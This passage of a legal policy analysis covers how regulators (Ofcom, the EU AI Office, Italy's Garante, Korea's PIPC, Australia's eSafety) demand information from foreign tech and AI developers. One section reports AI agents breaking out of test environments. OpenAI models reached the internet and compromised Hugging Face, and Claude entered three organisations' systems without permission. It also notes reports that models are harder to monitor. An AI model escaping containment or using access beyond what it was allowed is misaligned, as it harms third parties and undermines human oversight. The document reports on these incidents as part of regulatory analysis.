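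Ofcom has relied on that power. In the decision confirming the first fine, which Muffett quotes, it cited section 204(1) of the Act and wrote that the Act "expressly anticipates that it will have extra-territorial effect". It added that the Act doesn't cover all use of a service worldwide. The Act's clear wording avoids the problem that defeated the Serious Fraud Office in KBR. That wording should satisfy a British judge, but an American judge has no duty to give effect to an Act of Parliament.

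### What the treaty's text leaves open

Even if a section 100 notice were a criminal matter, the websites would still need to identify a rule that obliged Britain to use only the treaty. The main provisions of the 1994 treaty require each government to help when the other asks, but they don't require either government to make requests.

Governments can agree that a treaty must be used. The 1985 treaty between the United States and Canada requires a state seeking documents known to be in the other's territory to request them through the treaty, unless the two agree otherwise. It would be strange to read the same duty into every treaty that merely offers help.

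A good argument for requiring regulators to use the treaty is that it has safeguards for the requested state and the people in it, such as the right to refuse requests that would harm that state's essential interests. Those safeguards might seem pointless if either government could skip the treaty whenever it liked. The judges in KBR found a similar argument persuasive when they had to interpret a vague British statute. It is less persuasive as a reading of the treaty, because the treaty still lets Britain obtain an order from an American court, which it can't do by emailing the developer, and the safeguards are a reasonable condition for getting that order.

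Even if the treaty required regulators to use it first, a company would struggle to enforce that requirement because the treaty, like other American MLATs, gives private parties no new rights. If Britain broke its promise to the United States by emailing a demand directly to 4chan, the State Department could complain, but 4chan would probably have no claim under the treaty.

The Online Safety Act allows Ofcom to serve notices by email, including to an address that the company publishes for people to contact it, which probably explains why Ofcom copied in 4chan's advertising and press teams. Service is partly meant to make sure that the recipient knows about the demand, and 4chan plainly did, because its lawyers answered quickly. But formal service is also meant to show respect for the country where the recipient is, and a reply from 4chan's lawyers doesn't mean that the American government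 has consented.

### Valid in London, without force in Washington

Much of the confusion in this dispute comes from treating separate legal questions as one. A notice can be valid under the law of the state that sent it but have no force in the country where the company is. Whether the regulator can collect a fine is a third question.

The notices to 4chan are probably valid in Britain. The websites could have tested this in the British courts, as Judge Contreras pointed out, but they sued in Washington instead. Meta, X and TikTok went to court in London to challenge Ofcom's February 2026 demands for detailed statistics on content moderation. X said that answering would take months and cost millions of pounds, according to The Insider's *Meta, TikTok и X проиграли суд в Великобритании и должны раскрыть данные*. The High Court found that the companies had not shown the requests to be disproportionately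 burdensome, Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reported. These companies have a lot of business in Britain to protect, so they had good reason to argue about the size of the demand instead of ignoring it.

In the United States, by contrast, no court has ordered 4chan to answer Ofcom's notice. Until one does, 4chan can ignore the notice without breaking American law. The notice can still be valid in Britain, where 4chan's managers could in principle face prosecution if they visited.

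Ofcom's prospects of collecting its fines are poor. In October 2026 its chief executive told a parliamentary committee that companies had paid two of the eleven fines issued under the Act since March 2025 (Tsai, *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*, 2026). Ofcom had taken legal advice on whether it could collect from companies without British assets. But it held no risk assessments or strategy documents on the subject, according to another of its replies, dated 17 April (Ofcom, *Freedom of Information request*, 2026).

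A notice can be useful even if the regulator can't collect a fine. Byrne wrote that Ofcom had sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four had refused, all of them his clients. He has an obvious interest in presenting his clients as the only ones brave enough to fight, and he may not know about companies that stayed silent or blocked British visitors. But if he is roughly right, most recipients dealt with Ofcom without a treaty request.

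### A plane crash in Iowa

Courts elsewhere have considered whether a treaty excludes other methods, and the best-known ruling is American. In 1980 a small French-built plane crashed in Iowa. People injured in the crash sued the manufacturer, Aérospatiale, in a federal court and asked it for documents that were in France. The company replied that the plaintiffs had to request them through the Hague Evidence Convention.

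In 1987, all nine justices of the US Supreme Court agreed that the Convention was not the only permitted way to obtain evidence abroad. Its drafters had written that a court "may" send a letter of request, which made sending one optional. They had also let each member refuse requests for pre-trial disclosure of documents. The justices thought it unlikely that the United States had given up its own procedures for one that other countries could partly block.

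Four justices thought litigants should normally have to try the Convention first, but the majority told judges to decide case by case. Judges were to weigh how important the documents are, how specific the request is, whether the information originated in the United States, whether there is another way to get it, and how much each country's interests would suffer.

A judge in A who used that test would probably let the regulator ask for the agent's logs directly, even though they originated in B. The same test would give more protection to the developer's pre-release evaluations if they contained details of how to make a weapon.

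The ruling is a limited precedent for regulators because Aérospatiale was already a defendant in the American court, which could punish it for refusing to comply, and because the treaty concerned civil cases. But the ruling makes it awkward for the United States to argue that other countries must use their treaties with it. Congress took much the same view as the Court when it passed the CLOUD Act.

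### What Brazil and Canada decided

Brazil's highest court, the Supreme Federal Court, considered a criminal treaty in ADC 51. Brazilian judges had been ordering the local offices of American technology companies to produce users' messages. An association of technology companies asked the court to declare that Brazil's MLAT with the United States and its rules on letters rogatory were constitutional, hoping that judges would then have to use them.

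In February 2023 the court upheld the treaty and the rules, as the association had asked, but rejected its argument and said that Brazilian authorities may also approach the companies directly. They can do so in cases covered by Brazil's internet law, which applies if a company collects data in Brazil and either offers services to people there or has a group company in the country. The court also asked Congress and the government to improve the law and negotiate new agreements, which suggests that it didn't consider direct requests a complete solution.

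The Canadian case is closer to the invented one because the demand went to a foreign parent company. In April 2024, Canadian police obtained an order against OVH, a French company that rents out servers, for customer data linked to four internet addresses. The servers were in France, Britain and Australia. OVH has a Canadian subsidiary, but the police wanted data controlled by the parent. OVH objected that Canada should use its MLAT with France and that answering directly would be a crime under France's blocking statute. That law forbids giving certain information to foreign authorities outside official channels.

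In September 2025 an Ontario judge refused to cancel the order. OVH did business in Canada, and the judge considered that enough presence for a Canadian court to order it to produce the data. The existence of a treaty didn't take that power away. OVH asked a higher court to review the decision.

Both rulings concern whether a direct request is valid under the law of the country making it. A Brazilian judge can say that Brazilian law permits the request, but can't change what American law allows the company to disclose. The Ontario judge could decide what Canadian law required of OVH, but couldn't protect its staff in France from French law. Both cases also concerned users' data in criminal investigations, where a treaty was available, so a regulator with no crime to investigate has a better reason for not using one.

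### The Florida order

The decision that seems most helpful to 4chan came from a court in the recipient's country. In February 2025, Trump Media, which runs the social network Truth Social, and the video site Rumble sued Alexandre de Moraes, a judge on Brazil's Supreme Federal Court. He had ordered Rumble to close the accounts of a Brazilian commentator living in the United States and to appoint a representative in Brazil. The companies asked a federal court in Florida for a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that would have declared his orders unenforceable in the United States.

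The judge, Mary Scriven, refused on 25 February to block the Brazilian orders because nobody had tried to enforce them in the United States. But she wrote that, on the record before her, de Moraes had not served them under the Hague Service Convention or the MLAT between the two countries, and nobody had asked an American court to recognise them. The companies therefore did not have to comply with them in the United States.

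The order gives limited support to the idea that a treaty is the exclusive route. The judge had heard only from the companies, and she did not examine the text of either treaty. She described what de Moraes's orders could do inside the United States, not whether he had acted lawfully in Brazil. Her remark about recognition suggests that better service alone would not have made the orders enforceable in the United States, since a foreign order normally needs an American court's approval first.

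The Rumble case also differs from a regulator's request for information because de Moraes was acting in a criminal investigation, which is what an MLAT is for. It would make much less sense to fault a regulator checking on compliance for not using one. De Moraes also wanted Rumble to remove speech, which is more serious to an American judge than a request for a document.

### How the regulator in A should write its letter

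Country A's regulator is neither required nor able to use the treaty for a supervisory inquiry. It can weaken the developer's objections by writing the notice carefully.

The regulator's most useful step would be to leave out any criminal threat. Ofcom gained little from threatening prison, since it punished 4chan with ordinary fines anyway, and the threat gave the websites their best reason to invoke a criminal treaty. A civil fine also helped the British competition authority in its case against BMW and Volkswagen. If A's statute makes refusal a crime, the regulator can't hide that from the developer, but it can say that it intends to use only administrative penalties against a company abroad.

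The regulator should send the notice to an address where the developer accepts legal documents, ask for an acknowledgement, and send B's government a copy. Notifying B makes it harder for B to say later that A acted without its knowledge, though it doesn't amount to getting B's consent. Officials in B may also prefer a quiet conversation to a public dispute. Ofcom held no correspondence with the US Justice Department or the FBI about whether its penalties were enforceable against Americans, which looks like a missed opportunity.

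Finally, the regulator should keep its inquiry separate from any police investigation. If detectives in A want the managers' emails for a fraud case and ask the regulator to demand them as safety documents, the developer would be right to object that the detectives are avoiding the treaty. The regulator would also lose its best argument for writing to the developer directly, which is that nobody is investigating a crime.

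## What can the European Union demand from AI developers outside it?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use the European Union's AI Act to demand documents and access to models, and to have a dangerous model taken off the European market. The Act explicitly applies to companies outside the EU, and it requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. This largely avoids the problem Britain had with 4chan, which had nobody in the country to receive Ofcom's notices.

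### A foreign company with a European address

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI (GPAI) provider is a company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market under its own name, even free of charge. *Article 2*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies the Act to these providers whether they are "established or located within the Union or in a third country". A developer in California that offers its model to Europeans therefore has to comply even if all its staff and servers are in America. The Serious Fraud Office lost to KBR because the statute it relied on had no such clause.

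The Act can apply even to a model that a company only uses internally. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the duties apply if the company uses the model for something essential to a product or service it provides to others, or in a way that affects the rights of people in the EU.

Every provider must document its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models, which the AI Act treats as posing systemic risk, must also address dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological incidents, and AI acting outside human control. A model is generally in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. PPC Land reported that the provider must notify the Commission within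 two weeks once a model reaches that threshold or the provider expects it to.

Article 54 of the AI Act requires a provider outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the required documents, keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years, and supplies information when the AI Office makes a reasoned request. The AI Office can send its demands to the representative instead of the provider.

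The D.C. Circuit's objection to mailing a subpoena to Paris doesn't apply to a letter sent to a developer's representative in Dublin. The representative holds the technical documentation, so some of the evidence should also be in the EU, but incident logs and internal messages will usually still be outside it.

A representative who has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office why. These warnings could be valuable, but the AI Office will probably receive few of them because the provider chooses and pays the representative. The representative also has less to lose than a representative under the E-Evidence Regulation, who is liable along with the company, because the AI Act's fines for GPAI providers fall on the provider alone.

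A provider doesn't need a representative if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and certain other details, unless the model poses systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 53* has a similar exception for technical documentation. But these providers still have to publish a summary of their training data, and if one doesn't, the Commission may have to write to it abroad, much as Ofcom did with 4chan.

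### Documents first, then the model

Articles 91, 92 and 93 of the AI Act give the Commission three powers over providers of general-purpose AI models. The Commission exercises them mostly through its AI Office. A French or German regulator can't use these powers itself.

Article 91 lets the Commission send providers requests for information (RFIs). It can ask for the documents that the Act requires them to draw up, and for any other information it needs to assess whether they are complying. The request must contain much the same details as one in a competition case, including the deadline and the fines for a wrong or incomplete answer. The representative or a lawyer can reply, but the provider remains responsible for the answer.

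The Commission can also ask for access to the model and evaluate it under Article 92, and it can appoint outside experts to run the tests. In an ordinary compliance case, it must first put its questions in writing and find the answers insufficient to judge compliance. It doesn't have to exhaust written questions first if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise on enforcement.

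Under Article 93 the Commission can require a provider to correct its documentation, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also restrict the model's sale, or have the model withdrawn or recalled. A provider can avoid these measures by offering commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

The maximum fine under the European Commission's *Article 101* is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies whether the provider broke one of the Act's main rules, refused access to a model or ignored an RFI. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum for ignored requests, 1 percent or €7.5 million, but those figures come from Article 99's fines for giving false information to national authorities. For a developer with a turnover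 of €20 billion, the mistake would understate the maximum by €400 million.

The Commission has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and the fine must be proportionate. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. It is less clear whether the Commission can charge a provider for each day it fails to respond, as the CMA did with BMW. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments in its rules for calculating the amount, but the sentence that creates the power mentions only fines.

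The Commission can ask a model developer for written explanations, and Article 92 allows for an optional "structured dialogue" about internal tests and safeguards, but none of these articles provides for questioning the developer's staff. The Commission's AI Office also supervises AI systems (finished products such as chatbots or agents) that a company has built on its own model. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, it can interview people and inspect premises when it investigates those systems.

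### What the Commission can do with a model

The European Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), shortly before its powers took effect. The regulation dates from 20 July and entered into force on 10 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Article 92 of the Act mentions access through an API, the interface that lets one program use another over a network, and through other suitable means, including source code. Under the Regulation, the Commission can also ask for the model's weights, the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while using it. It can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also specify how fast the model must respond, so that a company can't technically comply while making the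 tests too slow to be practical.

The Commission can also require the developer to turn off any logging that would record what the testers do. Otherwise the developer could see which questions the testers ask and train the model to give better answers next time. But without those logs, the developer lacks a full record of who has used a valuable model, so the testers' own security is very important. The Regulation requires outside experts to have security procedures and to keep what they learn confidential. The Commission must consider the experts' business ties to any provider over at least the previous twelve months, and the developer can object to an expert it considers biased or unqualified.

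The Commission could access the weights without taking a copy by having its testers work on the developer's computers. This would make a conflict with export rules in the developer's home country less likely.

In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and prima facie evidence of an infringement. The Commission can then keep a model off the market while it investigates.

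A developer challenging the Regulation would probably start with the provision that lets the Commission order a product kept off the market. The Commission made the Regulation under two clauses of the Act, which allow it to set out how evaluations work and what procedure leads to a fine. Such an order is hard to fit under either clause. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model's sale and that the Regulation only lets it act sooner. The list of access rights is easier to defend, because the Act's phrase "further appropriate technical means" is broad enough to include model weights.

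If the Commission opens proceedings and reaches preliminary findings against a provider, the provider has at least 21 days to answer them in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. This minimum doesn't apply to requests for information. The Commission sets those deadlines case by case and can extend them if the company gives good reasons. The provider can see the Commission's file only after it receives the findings. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the documents in full, but its employees receive versions without other companies' secrets.

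The Commission has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. A company therefore gains little by drawing out the correspondence.

### Mythos before August

The case of Claude Mythos shows how much the Commission had depended on companies' goodwill. Anthropic gave this model to selected organisations in spring 2026 because it could hack computer systems. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested it with the company's agreement, though no British law could have compelled Anthropic to allow this. In May the Commission still had no access, and it couldn't yet enforce the EU law that would have allowed it to compel the company.

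By June, Anthropic had offered to give the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access, according to Agence Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, pointed out that from August developers would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models. She had been asked whether the Commission had enough technical staff. The AI Office then had 140 employees, 40 of whom worked on AI safety.

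The new powers might not have settled the matter even if they had applied in May. They cover models on the EU market and, as the Commission reads the Act, some internal uses, but it is unclear whether they cover a model available only to a few selected organisations. A legal demand also takes time to prepare, whereas a company can invite testers in months before release, as Anthropic voluntarily did with the British institute. Compulsory access is more useful when a company has stopped inviting testers.

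The European Commission calls technical dialogues with providers its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. This is sensible for an office with few specialists, provided that companies believe it will use the formal powers if dialogue fails.

### The August requests

The EU's AI Office first used its power to demand information from developers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026. This date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who is likely to know it because he is a partner at a firm that acts as authorised representative for several providers. The article on Mondaq gives 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had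 already reported the requests on 26 August.

A Commission spokesman told Borak that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received the requests. According to the Mondaq article, there were two sets. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, external testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in the AI Office's informal dialogues.

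Some of the best-known developers may not have received a request at that stage. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported Virkkunen's explanation that the Commission did not need to write to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some. The Commission did not name the recipients, so its announcement doesn't show whether the companies in Asia included Chinese developers or whether any Chinese developers replied. This gap matters because Chinese law may limit what they can send.

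According to Mätzler, the document was titled "Simple request for information". A company may ignore a simple request under EU competition law, as it may a simple request about AI systems under the AI Act. But a GPAI provider that relied on the title would be taking a serious risk, because Article 91 has only one kind of request and Article 101 provides for a fine if a provider fails to comply with it. The Commission would have done better to choose another title, and a provider that misunderstood it could at least argue for a smaller fine.

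### Agents that got out of their tests

After two sets of incidents in the summer, the Commission could ask more specific questions. In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated environment for cybersecurity tests, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to KultureGeek, the models had exploited an unknown flaw in internal software. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that more than 700 agents took part in the attack.

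Anthropic then reported three incidents with its model Claude. A testing partner, Irregular, had set up an exercise incorrectly, giving Claude real internet access when it should have been in a simulation. KultureGeek reported that Claude got into the systems of three organisations without permission, mostly by simple means such as exploiting weak passwords. Because OpenAI's agents had to defeat a barrier and Claude did not, a regulator should ask OpenAI about containment and Anthropic about its supervision of contractors.

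Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews article cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). According to the European Commission, its Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, and Virkkunen told the panel's members that one topic of the requests was whether companies run their models in environments that the models can't break out of. Bloomberg later reported that in October the Commission had asked both companies for details of the breaches and had asked whether the breaches affected organisations in the EU.

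The Commission sent the companies more questions on Friday 6 November. A few days later, Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had been reporting incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that the newest models were becoming harder to monitor.

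KultureGeek reported that the Commission had the replies by 24 November, 18 days after the second letter. The Commission didn't need help from any American official. After 18 days, a treaty request for an ordinary company's records would probably still have been waiting for its first legal review in Washington.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) repeated that statement on 6 December, when the Commission had still not announced any proceedings. Opening proceedings would start the process that can end in a fine, but the Commission can ask for more information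 or evaluate a model without opening them.

The speed is impressive, but the Commission has received only the companies' own accounts. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups and two members of the European Parliament complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the Commission to develop the ability to check these declarations, and to move on to evaluations and fines if necessary. The threat of a fine for misleading answers helps with a dishonest company, but not with incidents the company hasn't noticed. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing.

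Evaluating the models would only partly solve this. Testers with full access could find out whether a model tends to break out of its environment, but they couldn't reconstruct what hundreds of agents did in July. The Commission needs the logs for that, and should probably ask for the raw records along with the companies' summaries.

### Are models in testing covered?

OpenAI and Anthropic's best legal defence is that the incidents happened during tests. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as quoted in SpringLex's *Article 2 Scope*, also leaves out models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the issue in October, and some lawyers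 thought the exclusion put the tests out of the Commission's reach.

The Commission has several replies, some stronger than others. One of the weaker ones is that the exclusion has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", and that the experiment affected Hugging Face, a real platform. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. Both companies meant to run a simulation, so the accident probably did not turn their experiment into real-world testing.

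Providers of the most advanced models have duties under the Act from an early stage. As Freshfields explains, two recitals in the Act's preamble call on providers to assess risks and protect a model against attack throughout its lifecycle. The Commission's guidelines state that the lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the long first phase of training on general data. Providers must also notify the Commission while they are still developing the model, a duty that would make little sense if the Act ignored everything before release. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

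The developers could correctly answer that, under EU law, a recital or a guideline can't override an article. And if all the duties began with pre-training, Article 2(8) would exclude little for advanced models.

One way to reconcile the two is to read the exclusion as temporary. While a company is only experimenting, it has to do little more than notify the Commission. Once it releases the model, it has to show that it managed the risks properly from the start, including during tests. The Act would never cover a model that the company doesn't release. This reading gives effect to both provisions, but it would also let a company avoid responsibility for a dangerous experiment by abandoning the model afterwards.

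Much may also depend on which models escaped. The exclusion in Article 2(8) covers only testing before a model is on the market. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the guidelines count everything the original provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so later versions are never new models. If a company already sold one version in Europe and was testing another from the same run, the Commission can argue that the model was on the market and the exclusion no longer applied. That argument is much harder to make if the agents ran on a model from a new run that nobody outside the company had used. This is probably one reason the Commission has asked the companies which models were involved.

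The dispute affects fines more than requests for information. OpenAI and Anthropic sell other models in Europe, and the Commission may ask for whatever it needs to assess whether they comply with the Act. How a company contains its agents in July is relevant to whether its security is adequate for the model it sells in August. The Commission also can't know whether the exclusion applies until it learns which model was involved and when the company released it. The President of the EU's General Court accepted similar reasoning in the Nuctech case. So the requests look lawful even if the Commission finds no infringement.

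### The damaged order books as an EU case

If country A is an EU member state, its AI regulator can pass the matter to the AI Office. The AI Office oversees both the developer's model and the agent because the same company built them. The affected firms can also report the developer directly, through a complaint tool that the AI Office launched in August.

An AI developer with no office in the EU should still have a representative there. The AI Office can send its request to the representative, starting with the technical documentation, which the representative should have on file. The AI Office should also be able to obtain records of pre-release tests. If the model poses systemic risk, the AI Act requires the developer to test it for dangers and document the tests, wherever it does the work.

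The Commission may not be able to demand the logs. Article 91 lets it ask for information to check compliance with the Act, so it has to connect the logs to one of the developer's duties. If the model is advanced, the Commission can cite the duty to track and report serious incidents, and argue that the firms' losses amount to serious harm to property. Providers of smaller models don't have that duty, so the AI Office would have to rely on its powers over the agent as an AI system. It should then request the logs by formal decision, since a company may ignore a simple request.

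A might get the explanation it wants from the developer's staff through those same powers. The AI Office can interview people when it investigates an AI system. An engineer in country B could agree to answer by video, but the Office couldn't compel one who refused.

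## What have other states demanded from AI developers abroad, and what did they receive?

Most states have no equivalent of the AI Act, so their regulators have questioned foreign AI developers under privacy and online safety laws. These laws let a regulator ask what a company does with people's data or what its chatbot shows to children, but give it much less chance of finding out whether a model is dangerous. Still, several of these cases have already produced an outcome, whereas the European Commission is still assessing what OpenAI and Anthropic sent it.

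### DeepSeek in Rome and Seoul

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model, and within days its chatbot topped Apple's US app store. Regulators in Italy and South Korea wrote to the company, which had no representative in either country.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote on 28 January to the two companies in Hangzhou and Beijing that run the service. It relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which covers companies outside the EU if they offer services to people inside it. The Garante asked which personal data the companies collected, where they got it, why they needed it, on what legal basis they used it, and whether they kept it in China. It also asked what information they used to train the model. QuotidianoPiù (2025) reported that they had 20 days to answer.

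DeepSeek answered the next day. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the companies said that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. The Garante found that the app was gone from the stores, but that the website still worked and people who had already registered could log in. It concluded that the companies were offering their service in Italy.

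On 30 January, two days after its first letter, the Garante ordered the companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The order took effect when they received it. The Garante treated their reply as a violation of Article 31 of the GDPR, which requires companies to cooperate with the authority, because it left the main questions unanswered. The Garante also found that DeepSeek should have appointed a representative in the EU. It warned that disobeying the order could lead to fines and a criminal penalty.

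Italy therefore received little more than DeepSeek's denial that the law applied to it. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reported that the ban was still in force a year on. The Garante's haste did not cause the denial, which came before the order, but the Garante could have used the remaining 18 days to press for a proper answer. It had blocked ChatGPT in much the same way in March 2023, and OpenAI changed its privacy notices and got the ban lifted within weeks. DeepSeek had less reason to make such changes because it had just said it didn't want the Italian market.

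Other European authorities did no better, at least in public. Ireland's regulator sent DeepSeek questions on 29 January 2025, and Christakis and Raj could find no published information about what followed. In May the Berlin regulator asked the company to bring its data transfers into line with the GDPR or withdraw its apps from Germany. When DeepSeek did neither, the regulator notified Apple and Google that the app was illegal content, but both left it in their stores. Yet DeepSeek had by then started to follow parts of the GDPR, which it had said didn't apply to it. It had added a section on European users' rights to its privacy policy and, in late May, appointed an EU representative.

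South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), got much more. It emailed questions to DeepSeek under the country's Personal Information Protection Act, and Asia Business Daily's *PIPC Raises Security Concerns Over DeepSeek* reported that it also sought the company's cooperation through diplomatic channels. DeepSeek replied, named a representative in Korea, and on 15 February stopped new downloads of its app, though existing users could keep using it. Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information* reported that DeepSeek paused downloads on the PIPC's recommendation.

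The PIPC's head of investigations said in *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* that DeepSeek had handed over documents during the inquiry about its transfers of data abroad. The PIPC reported on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent users' data to four companies in China and the United States without asking or telling the users. This included what people typed into the chatbot, which DeepSeek sent to Volcano, a cloud service belonging to TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it used Volcano to improve security and the app's design. The PIPC replied that this did not require the text of people's prompts, and DeepSeek stopped sending it.

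DeepSeek also told the PIPC that it had never recorded the rhythm of users' typing, although its privacy policy said it did. The company said the policy was written before it had decided what to collect. This is believable but hard to check, because a regulator in Seoul can see what an app sends from a phone but not what the company keeps on a server in China.

Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data* reports that the PIPC recommended that DeepSeek destroy the prompts it had sent to Volcano, find a legal basis for any further transfers, and publish its policy in Korean. If a company accepts such recommendations within ten days, they become a binding order, and it must report on its compliance within 60 days. DeepSeek resumed downloads on 28 April. Christakis and Raj write that it accepted the recommendations, but the headline of Asia Business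 Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* says it accepted them only in part. The difference may be due to milder recommendations that the PIPC had also made on points where the law was unclear. Digital Policy Alert lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025.

The two regulators had similar legal powers over a company with no local office, so the law can't explain much of the difference. But the Korean procedure gave DeepSeek a way to return to the market, which required it to answer questions. The regulator in A would do well to copy that. Banning the agent on the third day would protect the other firms in A, but the regulator might then never see the logs.

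### Four chatbot companies in Australia

On 16 October 2025 Australia's eSafety Commissioner sent notices to four American companies whose chatbots act as friends or romantic partners: Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Glimpse.AI (which runs Nomi), Chai Research and Chub AI. The Commissioner issued them under the Online Safety Act 2021, the same law as the notice to X Corp., and asked how far each company met the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations. A company can be fined for not answering a notice, but not for falling short of the Expectations. MLex's *AI-companion providers served with legal notices, Australian regulator says* (2025) gives the maximum fine as A$825,000 a day.

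The Commissioner asked the companies how many people worked on safety, which models each service ran on, what data went into training them, whether anyone had tested them for failures, and what filters checked the users' messages and the chatbots' replies. Their answers had to cover July to September 2025.

All four companies answered. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* records that Nomi had seven staff, none dedicated to safety. Chub AI also had no safety staff, and it had no tools to check what its models produced. It relied only on choosing models that it believed were less likely to produce adult content. Character.AI reported that 37 people worked on safety and that it had filters on nearly all its models. None of the companies had a robust way of telling whether a user was a child.

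eSafety did not test any of these claims. The worst admissions are probably true, since a company has little reason to invent them, but the more flattering answers deserve some suspicion.

The Commissioner also asked how often the companies' filters made mistakes. Chub AI had no figures. Nomi had once recorded some but had stopped, Chai rated its tools as having a high, medium or low error rate, and Character.AI said that its monitoring methods did not produce such a number. A regulator can't obtain a measurement that nobody made, even with a bigger fine, so these answers were not exactly refusals. The same could easily happen in A if the developer never set up its agent to keep logs, so a duty to keep records needs to come before any power to demand them.

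The companies then changed their services in different ways:

- Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users in early 2026 and removed the chat function for those under 18.
- Chai ended free access in Australia by 8 March 2026, so users now need a paid subscription to chat.
- Nomi added a hidden instruction telling its chatbots to reject child abuse material and encouragement of self-harm, and promised better age checks.
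- Chub AI blocked Australian users altogether.

eSafety counts Chub AI's departure among the positive developments since it sent the notices. But its own findings date the block to 1 October, about two weeks before Chub AI received one, so the notice can't have been the cause. The company may have expected trouble, since it was already hiding some chatbots from Australians. Anyone who searched for them saw a message saying that the law restricted them and suggesting a VPN, a tool that disguises where a user is.

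Chub AI answered the notice even though it had already left the market, which is encouraging for regulators, who might expect to lose leverage once a company leaves. Its response also gives the regulator in A a reason to send its notice promptly and to ask about a period when the developer was still selling there.

### Grok, blocked in two countries and questioned in a third

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including more than 23,000 of children.

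Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices to X Corp. and xAI in early January 2026, demanding that they prevent such images. In their replies, the companies relied mainly on users reporting abuse, which the regulator considered inadequate. On 10 January Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, using its rules on prohibited content in private online services. Malaysia followed the next day under its Communications and Multimedia Act. Malaysia lifted its block later that month and Indonesia on 1 February, after the companies promised further safeguards. Indonesia kept the option of blocking Grok again.

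The effect of the blocks is hard to judge. xAI had already stopped Grok's account on X from making sexualised images of real people on 8 January, and it extended the restriction to the separate Grok app on 14 January. By then it was also under pressure from several other governments, including France, where prosecutors were investigating X. A block is a quick way to demand a change to a product but a rather poor way to get records, because the company can satisfy the government by fixing the product and promising to comply. In A, a block would also cut off the firms that still depend on the agent.

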